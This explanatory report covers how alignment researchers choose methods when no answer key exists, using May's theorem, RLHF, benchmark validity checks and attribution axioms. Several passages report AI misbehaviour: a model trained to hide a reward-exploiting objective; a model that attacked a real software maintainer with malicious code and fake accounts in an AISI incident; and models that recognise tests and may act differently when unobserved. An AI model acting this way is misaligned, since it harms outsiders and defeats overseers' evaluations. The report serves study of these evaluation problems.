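# When alignment should rely on axioms and when on empirical checks

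## Choosing a method when there is no answer key

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers often need a method that turns a messy situation into a score or a verdict, such as how much each word of a prompt contributed to a model's answer, which of two answers a divided group of people prefers, how far apart two descriptions of a goal are, or how badly an action disturbs its surroundings. Several methods usually exist for each job, and they give different results. For most of these jobs nobody knows the right results, so researchers can't choose a method by testing them all on cases with known answers and keeping the one with the fewest errors.

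Researchers here lack *ground truth*, meaning correct answers, obtained independently of the method being judged, against which they can score its output. If a company labels its data by majority vote and then grades majority voting against those labels, the method will get a perfect score whether or not the labels are correct. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the lack of ground truth with two requests to a chatbot. A question about who is president of the United States has a right answer, but a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish doesn't, so a reader comparing two such poems can only say which one they prefer.

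Without an answer key, researchers can specify the properties any acceptable method must have and prove which methods have them. They can also build a test that seems close enough to the real question and measure how methods perform on it. Both approaches produce a recommendation, but both rest on assumptions that the proof or measurement does not support.

### Training from human feedback

Much of the practical interest in this problem comes from the way developers train chatbots, which takes three terms to describe.

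A *reward model* gives any response a score for how good people would find it. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model until the preferred responses tend to score higher. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

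A *policy* is what a trained system does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each possible action. For a chatbot, it is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model scores the chatbot's responses in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Since the scores only approximate what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its starting point. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where developers have an answer key because a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they also train directly against that check.

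For everything else, human comparisons are an unreliable answer key. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Different people agreed even less often in the data behind *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement among annotators (the people who label such data). The two experts who judged an item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

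### What an axiom is

People who take the mathematical route begin by stating in ordinary words the properties they want a method to have, such as "treat all voters alike." These properties are called *desiderata*. An *axiom* is a desideratum stated in exact mathematical form.

Most people learn at school that an axiom is a self-evident truth. *Axioms in Mathematical Practice* (Schlimm, 2013) describes this as an orthodox view and argues that it fits poorly with how mathematicians use axioms. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025), a paper on social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, contrasts the logician's axiom, which is "obviously true", with the social choice theorist's, which is "obviously desirable". Mathematics can't prove that an axiom is desirable. The case for it has to come from ethics, philosophy or common sense, and a reasonable person may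 reject it. From here on, this report uses "axiom" in the social choice theorist's sense.

A mathematician can try to prove two kinds of theorem about a list of axioms. A *uniqueness theorem*, also called a characterization, is a proof that exactly one method, or one family of methods, satisfies the whole list. An *impossibility theorem* is a proof that no method does. An *empirical check* instead measures how a method performs on cases, against either ground truth or a stand-in for it.

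### May's theorem

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved a uniqueness theorem about voting between two options. Majority rule is the only method that satisfies the theorem's three axioms.

Suppose n people choose between x and y. Write each vote as 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for no preference. A rule f takes the list of votes D₁, …, Dₙ and returns 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 for a tie. Majority rule returns 1 when x has more votes than y, −1 when it has fewer, and 0 when the numbers are equal. (May also listed as a condition that the rule must return exactly one result for every list of votes. Later authors tend to build this into the definition of a rule.)

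Hansen (2009), a set of slides with the same title as May's paper, gives an example rule for each axiom that breaks only that axiom. These examples are a quick way to see what each axiom excludes.

*Anonymity*: if voters swap votes with one another, the result stays the same. This excludes a rule under which one person's vote counts twice.

*Neutrality* requires that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ). This excludes a two-thirds rule that favours y, under which x wins only with more than twice as many votes as y. Under that rule, six votes for x and three for y produce a tie, but if all nine voters switch sides, y wins outright.

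*Positive responsiveness* requires that if x is winning or tied and one person moves towards x, then x wins alone. This excludes a unanimity rule, which declares a tie unless everyone agrees. Under that rule, a five-to-four vote is a tie, and it remains a tie if one voter switches to make it six to three.

Each axiom eliminates most of the rules that remain. When three voters must each choose x or y, there are eight possible lists of votes and three possible results for each (x, y or a tie), so the formula in *A tour of social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) gives 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. Under anonymity, only the number of votes for x matters. It can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 rules. Adding neutrality leaves nine, because the results for 2 and 3 votes determine the results for 1 and 0. These nine include majority rule, the unanimity rule, a rule under which the minority always wins, and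 a rule that always declares a tie. Positive responsiveness eliminates all of them except majority rule.

For the general proof, suppose x and y have equally many votes and the rule picks x. If every vote is reversed, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But the reversed list contains as many votes of each kind as the original, so anonymity requires the rule to pick x again, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a win for y, so an even split gives a tie. Now suppose x leads by one vote. If one of x's supporters switches to "no preference", the split is even and the result is a tie. If that person switches back, positive responsiveness makes x the winner. Repeating this step proves the result for a lead of two, three and so on, and neutrality covers every case in which y leads.

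Small changes in the wording of an axiom matter. Manning uses a weaker form of positive responsiveness, in which extra support for x never hurts x. The unanimity rule and the permanent tie both satisfy that condition, so Manning has to add that the rule should produce as few ties as possible. If the number of voters is even and every vote must produce a winner, anonymity and neutrality cannot both hold, because neither axiom allows a way to break an even split. This impossibility matters in practice. The annotator pools in *Whose Gold?* have two members each, so majority rule gives a tie whenever they disagree. Any fixed convention for turning that tie into a label must favour one annotator or one response, and on that corpus it would do so for about half the items.

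### From axioms to a choice of method

May's theorem is a piece of mathematics. Getting from it to "label this data by majority vote" takes an argument with three premises:

1. The mathematical objects represent the real question.
2. Every acceptable method satisfies the axioms.
3. Only this method satisfies the axioms.

Therefore, use this method.

A uniqueness theorem proves only premise 3. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, two ways of dividing a result among the things that produced it, are justified by the same form of argument, and there too the theorem proves only one of the three premises.

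The mathematical objects can misrepresent the question. May's setting records each person's preference as 1, 0 or −1, which leaves out how strongly they prefer x and whether x is correct. If two annotators like a fluent answer that names the wrong president and a third spots the error, majority rule picks the wrong answer even though it aggregates the preferences correctly. The setting also assumes that each person has a settled preference to report, which seems doubtful given how often people's choices change within three days.

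An acceptable method can also violate an axiom. When the two options are "this response is safe to release" and "it is not", many people would want the rule to lean towards caution, which neutrality forbids. The two-thirds rule is then a sensible design, and neutrality should be dropped. Anonymity should likewise be dropped if one annotator is a doctor and the question is medical. Endriss and Schmidtlein offer their axioms as properties that a designer should seriously consider, and say that nobody need accept them in all circumstances.

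Even the proved premise holds only under the conditions of its proof. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, point out that with three or more options, many rules satisfy versions of May's conditions, including point systems that give more points for higher ranks. Uniqueness can fail with two options as well. Suppose the number of voters is even, everyone takes a side, and exact ties never occur. Then a rule that declares a tie unless one option leads by more than two votes satisfies all three axioms, because the one-vote change that would reveal a violation produces an even split, which is excluded. Horan, Osborne and Sanver later had to correct the statement of May's theorem in their published paper. Anyone who borrows a uniqueness theorem should check each of its conditions.

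The argument also has a logical gap. Premises 2 and 3 together show that if an acceptable method exists, it is this one, but they do not show that one exists. The surviving method may have a defect that nobody thought to write down as an axiom. The gap is clearest with an impossibility theorem, such as Arrow's theorem on ranking three or more options. No method satisfies all the axioms, so either some acceptable method violates an axiom or there is no acceptable method.

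Some researchers think axioms are the right tool when there is no answer key, because there is nothing else to appeal to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, says that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. On this view, choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. That seems right where there is no fact of the matter. But which inputs a model relied on is a question about its mechanism, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

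### From tests to a choice of method

The argument from an empirical check has premises of its own:

1. This test measures what matters.
2. The method does well on the test.
3. The cases of use resemble the test cases.

Therefore, use this method.

Here the measurement supports premise 2. Whether the test measures what matters is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half used a contested definition of what they tested or no definition at all, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. A test without such evidence may still be valid, but its users can't tell whether it is. Human preference tests have a known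 version of this problem, and Lambert lists flattery and length among the biases that get into preference data.

A good result may also be luck. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, reports that only 16% of the benchmark papers in the same review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters when samples are small. The 68.0% consistency figure above comes from 75 comparisons, all made by the same ten people. Even on the generous assumption that the comparisons are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 79%. Agreement between tests can also mislead. In *Whose Gold?*, two pools of annotators disagreed on many individual items and still ranked six models identically, but with ten models, the same amount of disagreement changed the ranking with probability 0.86.

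Test cases are especially likely to stop resembling cases of use in RLHF, because training itself changes the policy's responses. A reward model may predict people's choices well on the pairs they compared, but training then pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, which can be unlike anything in those pairs. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The penalty for moving away from the starting point is meant to limit this. It keeps the policy nearer to familiar cases but doesn't make the scores any more accurate.

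The two arguments can also be combined. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies social choice theory to the control of AI, proposes sampling many situations and counting how often a system violates an axiom. This is more realistic than demanding a proof when the system is large and partly random. The count is an empirical check, so the usual concerns about sampling apply. It also has the main weakness of the argument from axioms, because a low count is reassuring only if the axiom is worth satisfying.

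## Finding or making an answer key, and checking that it is sound

When researchers say they have no answer key, they may be missing any of four things. One is a fact about a system, such as which training examples led a chatbot to get a date wrong. Another is a forecast, such as whether a coding agent will attack other people's software once deployed. The third is a value judgement, such as how cautious a medical chatbot should be, which no measurement can settle. The fourth is an agreed concept. Two engineers can accept the same account of a failed project and still name different causes, because by "cause" one means the first mistake and the other means the last chance to prevent the failure.

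Only facts and forecasts can have ground truth. A survey can establish what people value, but that is a fact about those people, and someone can accept the survey's findings and still think those values are wrong.

Many alignment questions mix concepts, value judgements and empirical claims. Answering "Is this model harmless?" requires a concept of harm, a judgement about how much harm to accept, and a fact or forecast about how often the model causes it. An answer key can only help with the last part, so it helps to settle the concept first. According to *Measuring what Matters*, alignment benchmarks often target properties whose definition is contested, such as "harmlessness".

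Once the question is clearly factual, an answer key is often available to anyone willing to pay for it.

### Retraining without some of the data

*Training-data attribution* methods score each training example's contribution to a model's output. The underlying factual question is what the model would have done without that example, which developers can answer by removing it and retraining the model. This is called counterfactual retraining.

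Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models, and removing one example from millions usually changes the output less than this random variation does. Researchers therefore remove many examples at once by training new models on random subsets of the data. They record how likely each model is to give the answer in question, and add up the attribution method's scores for the examples in its subset. If the method works, subsets with higher sums should produce models that are more likely to give the answer. Park and colleagues compared attribution methods this way in *TRAK* (2023), using image and text classifiers.

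Suppose a method gives training examples A, B, C and D the scores 3, 1, 0 and −1, and researchers retrain a toy model on four different pairs:

| Training data | Sum of scores | Probability of the answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 62% |
| A and C | 3 | 66% |
| B and D | 0 | 31% |
| C and D | −1 | 25% |

The method swaps the top two rows and ranks the others correctly. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of rows and d is the difference between a row's two ranks. Here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, where a perfect method would get 1 and a useless one about 0.

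This key is expensive. With 100 subsets, and five training runs on each to average out chance, it takes 500 runs. Nobody can do that with the largest models, so researchers use small ones and hope that the results carry over. (Querying the model directly is a much cheaper way to check some attributions.)

Retraining also measures something narrower than people sometimes want to know. If two documents both contain a fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both keeps the retrained model from learning it. A method that gives each document a low score has correctly predicted the effect of removing it alone, but it won't help someone who wants to know where the model learned the fact.

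### Planting a flaw

Researchers who put a flaw into a system know where it is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined several benchmarks for debugging AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. In these benchmarks, another model, the judge, reads the log of a failed run and identifies the step or agent that caused the failure. The builders of one benchmark, Who&When Pro, created their answer key by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make the agent err there, then letting the run continue. On 311 logs of an agent playing a text game, GPT-4.1 picked the right step 58.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 did slightly worse.

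The flaw can also be a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to avoid admitting it. Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had access to neither, did not.

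That result is encouraging for auditors who have full access, but it comes from only one objective and four teams. An exercise like this also needs models with no planted objective, because otherwise a team could score perfectly by reporting a hidden objective in every model. Planting an objective may also leave traces in the training data, whereas a natural objective might emerge from ordinary data that contains nothing suspicious.

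### Simulating the situation

A forecast gets its answer key when the event happens, which may be too late. A simulation gives an earlier and less reliable answer.

An incident in July 2026 allowed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models, to compare the two. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how models in the institute's cybersecurity tests acted against real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

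To find out whether this was an isolated event, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used an automated pipeline to generate 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Each also included outsiders the model had no permission to attack, such as volunteers maintaining public software. Because each scenario named the permitted target, the researchers could tell which actions went beyond it.

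Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Mythos 5's high rate fits what it did in July, which is some evidence that the simulation can predict real behaviour.

Both models scored zero, but their reasons for not attacking support different forecasts. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. A forecaster should therefore expect GPT-5.5 to attack more often where attacking is easier.

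### Asking experts

Experts can label cases by hand. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' logs. A question might be which policy led a customer-service agent to cancel a booking, or where the agent got the reservation number. GPT-5.6 proposed the answers, and people experienced with agent systems checked them. Two reviewers then audited the answers again and agreed on 97.2% of the 109 items they both saw.

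At least one reviewer flagged 246 of the 1,396 items (17.6%) because the stated source was doubtful, despite the high agreement between reviewers. Both figures can be right because two reviewers who doubt the same answer agree with each other. Reviewers may also accept a proposed answer that they would not have come up with themselves.

All the flags concerned plausible alternatives rather than clear mistakes. This suggests that the reviewers lacked a shared definition more often than they lacked a fact. In one log, an agent looked up a customer's postcode in the order history at step 12 and used it in another order at step 17, before the action in question. The official source is step 12, because the benchmark defines the source as the place where the information first appeared. Someone looking for the last place where the agent could have read the postcode might reasonably choose step 17.

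Disputed labels matter most when methods have similar scores. On A3Bench, the best new method found the source in 64.5% of cases and the best rival in 60.4%. That gap is much smaller than the share of flagged items, so the flagged items alone could have decided the ranking. Liu and colleagues removed all of them to check, and their method still scored higher. The reviewers also discussed each flagged item and agreed on one answer. That makes the key consistent, but the other answers could still be right.

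### Checks that need no key

Researchers can sometimes prove that there is a mistake without knowing any of the right answers. If two judges disagree about an item that has one correct label, at least one of them is mistaken. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) extends this idea to how often each judge uses each label.

Suppose two judges each label the same 100 answers "safe" or "unsafe". The first calls 60 safe and the second calls 20 safe. Nobody knows how many really are safe, so call that number k.

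- The second judge said "safe" only 20 times, so they recognized at most 20 of the k safe answers. If k is 34 or more, that is at most 20/34, or 59%.
- The first judge said "unsafe" only 40 times, so they recognized at most 40 of the 100 − k unsafe answers. If k is 33 or less, that is at most 40/67, or just under 60%.

One of these cases must hold, so whatever the true labels are, at least one judge recognizes fewer than 60% of the answers of one kind. A company that requires both judges to recognize at least 60% of each kind therefore knows that at least one of them fails.

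*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the method to 25 items from MT-Bench, where a judge compares answers from two chatbots and picks A, B or a tie. A panel of the benchmark's creators chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The paper concludes that the two judges cannot both exceed 46% accuracy on all three labels, but these counts don't support that. If the true labels were 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, the panel could be right on 5, 10 and 4 of them, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Both would then be right at least two thirds of the time on every label. The counts alone can rule out both judges passing only if the pass mark is above two thirds.

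Even a correct bound may be far from the true value. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of human experts on only about 14% of the ties.

The method also can't identify which judge is faulty or detect judges who make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model would probably pass, however bad they were. The method assumes that correct labels exist, but human experts agree on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and it treats the remaining 20% the same way whether the cause is carelessness or differences in taste. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though a large enough disagreement can prove that they are not all good.

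### Whether the test measures the right thing

Having a key doesn't make a test worth passing. The questions may have correct answers and still have little to do with the property that interests the researcher, which is the problem of construct validity. Psychologists developed formal ways to assess it for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They break it down into questions that also work for AI:

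- Do the tasks cover all the important parts of the property? (content validity)
- Do the tasks resemble real use? (ecological validity)
- Do the results predict later behaviour? (predictive validity)
- Do the results agree with other tests of the same property, and not with tests of different ones? (convergent and discriminant validity)

Few benchmark papers can answer all of these. *Measuring what Matters* reports that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on similar topics, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. For 12.3%, the only source of questions was data already at hand. To show why this matters, the paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on the exam and still fail with larger numbers.

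A test can also measure a skill it wasn't meant to measure. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured data format such as JSON, so a model that finds the right answer but makes a formatting mistake is scored as if its answer were wrong. The remedy is to test formatting separately or let the model try again.

These percentages are also based on expert labels. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The general finding that many benchmarks come with weak evidence of validity doesn't depend on them.

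### Shortcuts to the right answer

A judge can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. In one Who&When Pro log, the agent says it is ready to put down a book it never found. A judge should have to compare that statement with an earlier step to recognize the mistake.

Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time, so it can't compare steps with each other. It found the faulty step in all 311 logs, 41 points better than GPT-4.1. A rule that ignores the words and picks the last step with any written reasoning was right in 310 of the logs, because the builders' procedure had left the steps after the planted error without reasoning.

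A judge may not use a shortcut even when one exists. To test whether judges used this one, Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so neither had relied much on the gap. Models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points, after originally scoring between 99.7% and 100%. Anyone choosing a judge by its original score would therefore have picked a model that had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped.

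Planted errors can distort a comparison even without such an obvious trace. AFTraj, another of the benchmarks, has 108 planted failures and 55 that agents produced on their own. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 82 of the 163 right, but mostly not the same ones:

| Method | Planted failures | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

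The classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because AFTraj's builders included about two planted failures for every natural one. A developer debugging real agents will meet only natural failures, and on those GPT-4.1 is far ahead. However, all the coding failures in AFTraj are planted. When Xu and Gao looked only at tasks that involve using tools, the classifier's advantage on planted failures shrank from about 46 points to about 13, and with 68 cases even that could be chance. The type of task may therefore explain part of the difference between planted and natural failures, but the overall score still depends on the mix the builders chose.

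The scoring rule can be just as misleading, because partial credit can make a capable judge look barely better than a trivial baseline. In the benchmark Aegis, a judge names all the agents at fault in a group conversation. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and a baseline that always blames every agent scored 49.2%. When only the exact set of agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the baseline scored 1.5%.

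None of these checks required new labels. Before trusting a benchmark, its users can try to predict the answers from part of the input, move any clue they find, and recompute the ranking with a different mix of cases or a different score.

### Models that recognize tests

Models sometimes realize that they are being tested, which can bias the result in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm, so the test overstates the danger. A model that recognizes a test of its alignment may hold back, so the test understates it.

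Järviniemi and colleagues checked in two ways whether models recognized an alignment test. They read each model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts, and afterwards asked it what the evaluation was for. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked, it identified one in 45% of its answers. Neither number is the true rate of recognition, because the question may itself have prompted the idea, and the chain of thought may leave out things that affect what the model does. Whether a model recognized a test is a fact about the model, but nobody yet has an answer key for it.

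The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in the simulation, but they also recognized it as an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently tell whether these models are better aligned or better at spotting tests.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate might therefore be higher than it would be in a real setting, so the researchers left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident.

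They still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise, but they were real. A model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are fake is dangerous if it forms that belief too easily. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognized is much weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

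Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize and measure whether they have succeeded. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the deployment of a coding agent, and the models they tested could not reliably tell the resulting logs from real ones. Evaluators have to repeat this check for each new model. In a later round of sabotage tests, AISI still warned that its results should be read cautiously because of growing awareness of evaluation.

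### Rare failures and search

A realistic test that no model recognizes as a test can still miss a rare failure, and some ways of using a model search for rare outputs.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives a bad answer that the reward model scores higher than any good one. The company draws 2,000 independent answers, has people check them, and finds no such answers. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.15%. For n samples without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

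A rate of 0.15% may be acceptable for a chatbot that generates one answer per request. Suppose instead that the company generates 1,000 answers to each request and shows the user the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is a bad answer that the reward model overrates is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%. The reward model ranks such an answer first, so the user would see a bad answer for about 78% of requests, even though the system passed 2,000 checks without a failure.

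The problem here is that the bad answers score higher than the others. If they scored no better, the user would see one only 0.15% of the time, however many answers the company generated. Training against a reward model also searches for high scores, usually for longer, and it changes the chatbot as it goes. This is one reason a good result on a reward-model benchmark doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training.

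The 78% is an upper bound, and 2,000 clean samples are also consistent with a true rate of zero. To lower the bound for a 1,000-answer search to 5%, the company would need about 58,000 clean samples. These would also have to be independent and come from the same mix of requests that users send, since a thousand answers to each of two requests would provide very little evidence about a third.

The company can do better by testing the search itself. It can run the whole search on 60 typical requests, generating 1,000 answers to each (60,000 in total), and have people check only the 60 answers the search returns. If all 60 are good, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on how often the search returns a bad answer.

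## How axioms selected Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

An *attribution method* gives each input, or *feature*, of a model a number for its share in the output. A feature might be a pixel, a word or a loan applicant's income. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan chose their method by axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) because they couldn't find a test they trusted.

One test of an attribution method alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A large fall should mean that the method found the important pixels, but confidence may also fall just because the altered image is unlike anything the model saw in training. Another test measures how much of the total score lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the score went to the leaf. If the model uses leaves to recognize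 butterflies, the test penalizes a correct attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered images, a misbehaving model or a bad attribution method.

### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

The obvious way to score a feature is by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly, but this can give no credit to a feature that the output depends on. Suppose a model with one feature computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

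Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients on the way from a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for absence, such as a black image. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature moves. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole change in the output. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

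Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with six axioms:

- *Sensitivity(a)*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. This excludes the plain gradient.
- *Sensitivity(b)*, usually known as *dummy*: a feature that the function does not depend on gets 0. This excludes sharing the change equally among all features.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. This excludes several methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer.
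- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. This excludes sharing the change equally among the features the function depends on. With input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), that rule gives (1, 0) for the function x₁ and (0, 3) for x₂, but (2, 2) for x₁ + x₂.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This excludes doubling every score.
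- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores. This excludes switching the features from baseline to actual value in a fixed order and crediting each with the change that follows. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), whichever feature came last would get everything.

Implementation invariance matters in practice because different networks can compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of Deep SHAP, a layer-by-layer method, applied to x₁x₂x₃ with every feature at 1 and every baseline at 0. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

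### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is older and comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together. Let v(S) be what the players in group S would earn on their own, with v = 0 for the empty group. The Shapley value of player i is the amount i adds on joining, averaged over all orders in which the n players could join:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

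The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Suppose player 1 earns 1 alone, player 2 earns nothing alone, and together they earn 4. If player 1 joins first, player 1 adds 1 and player 2 adds 3. If player 2 joins first, player 2 adds nothing and player 1 adds 4. Each player's Shapley value is the average of what they add in the two orders, which is 2.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2.

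Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the total. *Symmetry* gives equal shares to players who add the same amount to every group, and *dummy* gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. *Additivity* requires that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of their shares in the two games.

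*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines the proof, which breaks each game into simple ones. The game above is the sum of a game that assigns 1 to any group containing player 1 and a game that assigns 3 only if both players are present. In the first, player 2 is a dummy, so the shares are (1, 0). In the second, the players are symmetric, so the shares are (1.5, 1.5). Additivity requires adding these shares, which gives (2.5, 1.5). Every game can be broken down this way, so the axioms determine the shares in every game.

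Both attribution methods come from economists' work on sharing the cost of a joint project. In that work, the function gives the cost of meeting everyone's demands, and the scores are the participants' bills. The Shapley–Shubik method raises the demands from zero to their full size one participant at a time and averages over all orders. The Aumann–Shapley method raises all demands together, in proportion, and Integrated Gradients is the same calculation with a baseline that need not be zero. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by cutting each feature's change into many small steps, treating every step as a player, and computing Shapley values. In a random order, the features then advance almost together, so for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

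### Where the two methods disagree

The function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). The question is how much of that increase to attribute to each variable.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller of the two inputs. The output there depends only on x₁, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0).

We can instead switch one feature at a time. If we switch x₁ first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises to 1 only when we switch x₂, so x₂ gets the credit. If we switch x₂ first, x₁ gets the credit. The average over both orders is (1/2, 1/2).

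Sundararajan and colleagues accept that averaging over orders also satisfies their axioms, and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The two results suit different questions. Someone who wants to raise the output further should look at x₁, because raising x₂ does nothing. But if the question is which feature the output depended on, the answer should name both, since resetting either to 0 brings the output back to 0.

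"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also gives two practical reasons for preferring Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so switching them from baseline to image one at a time takes 10,000 calls to the network, even for a single order. The switching also produces mixtures of image and baseline unlike anything in the training data.

### The uniqueness proof and its repair

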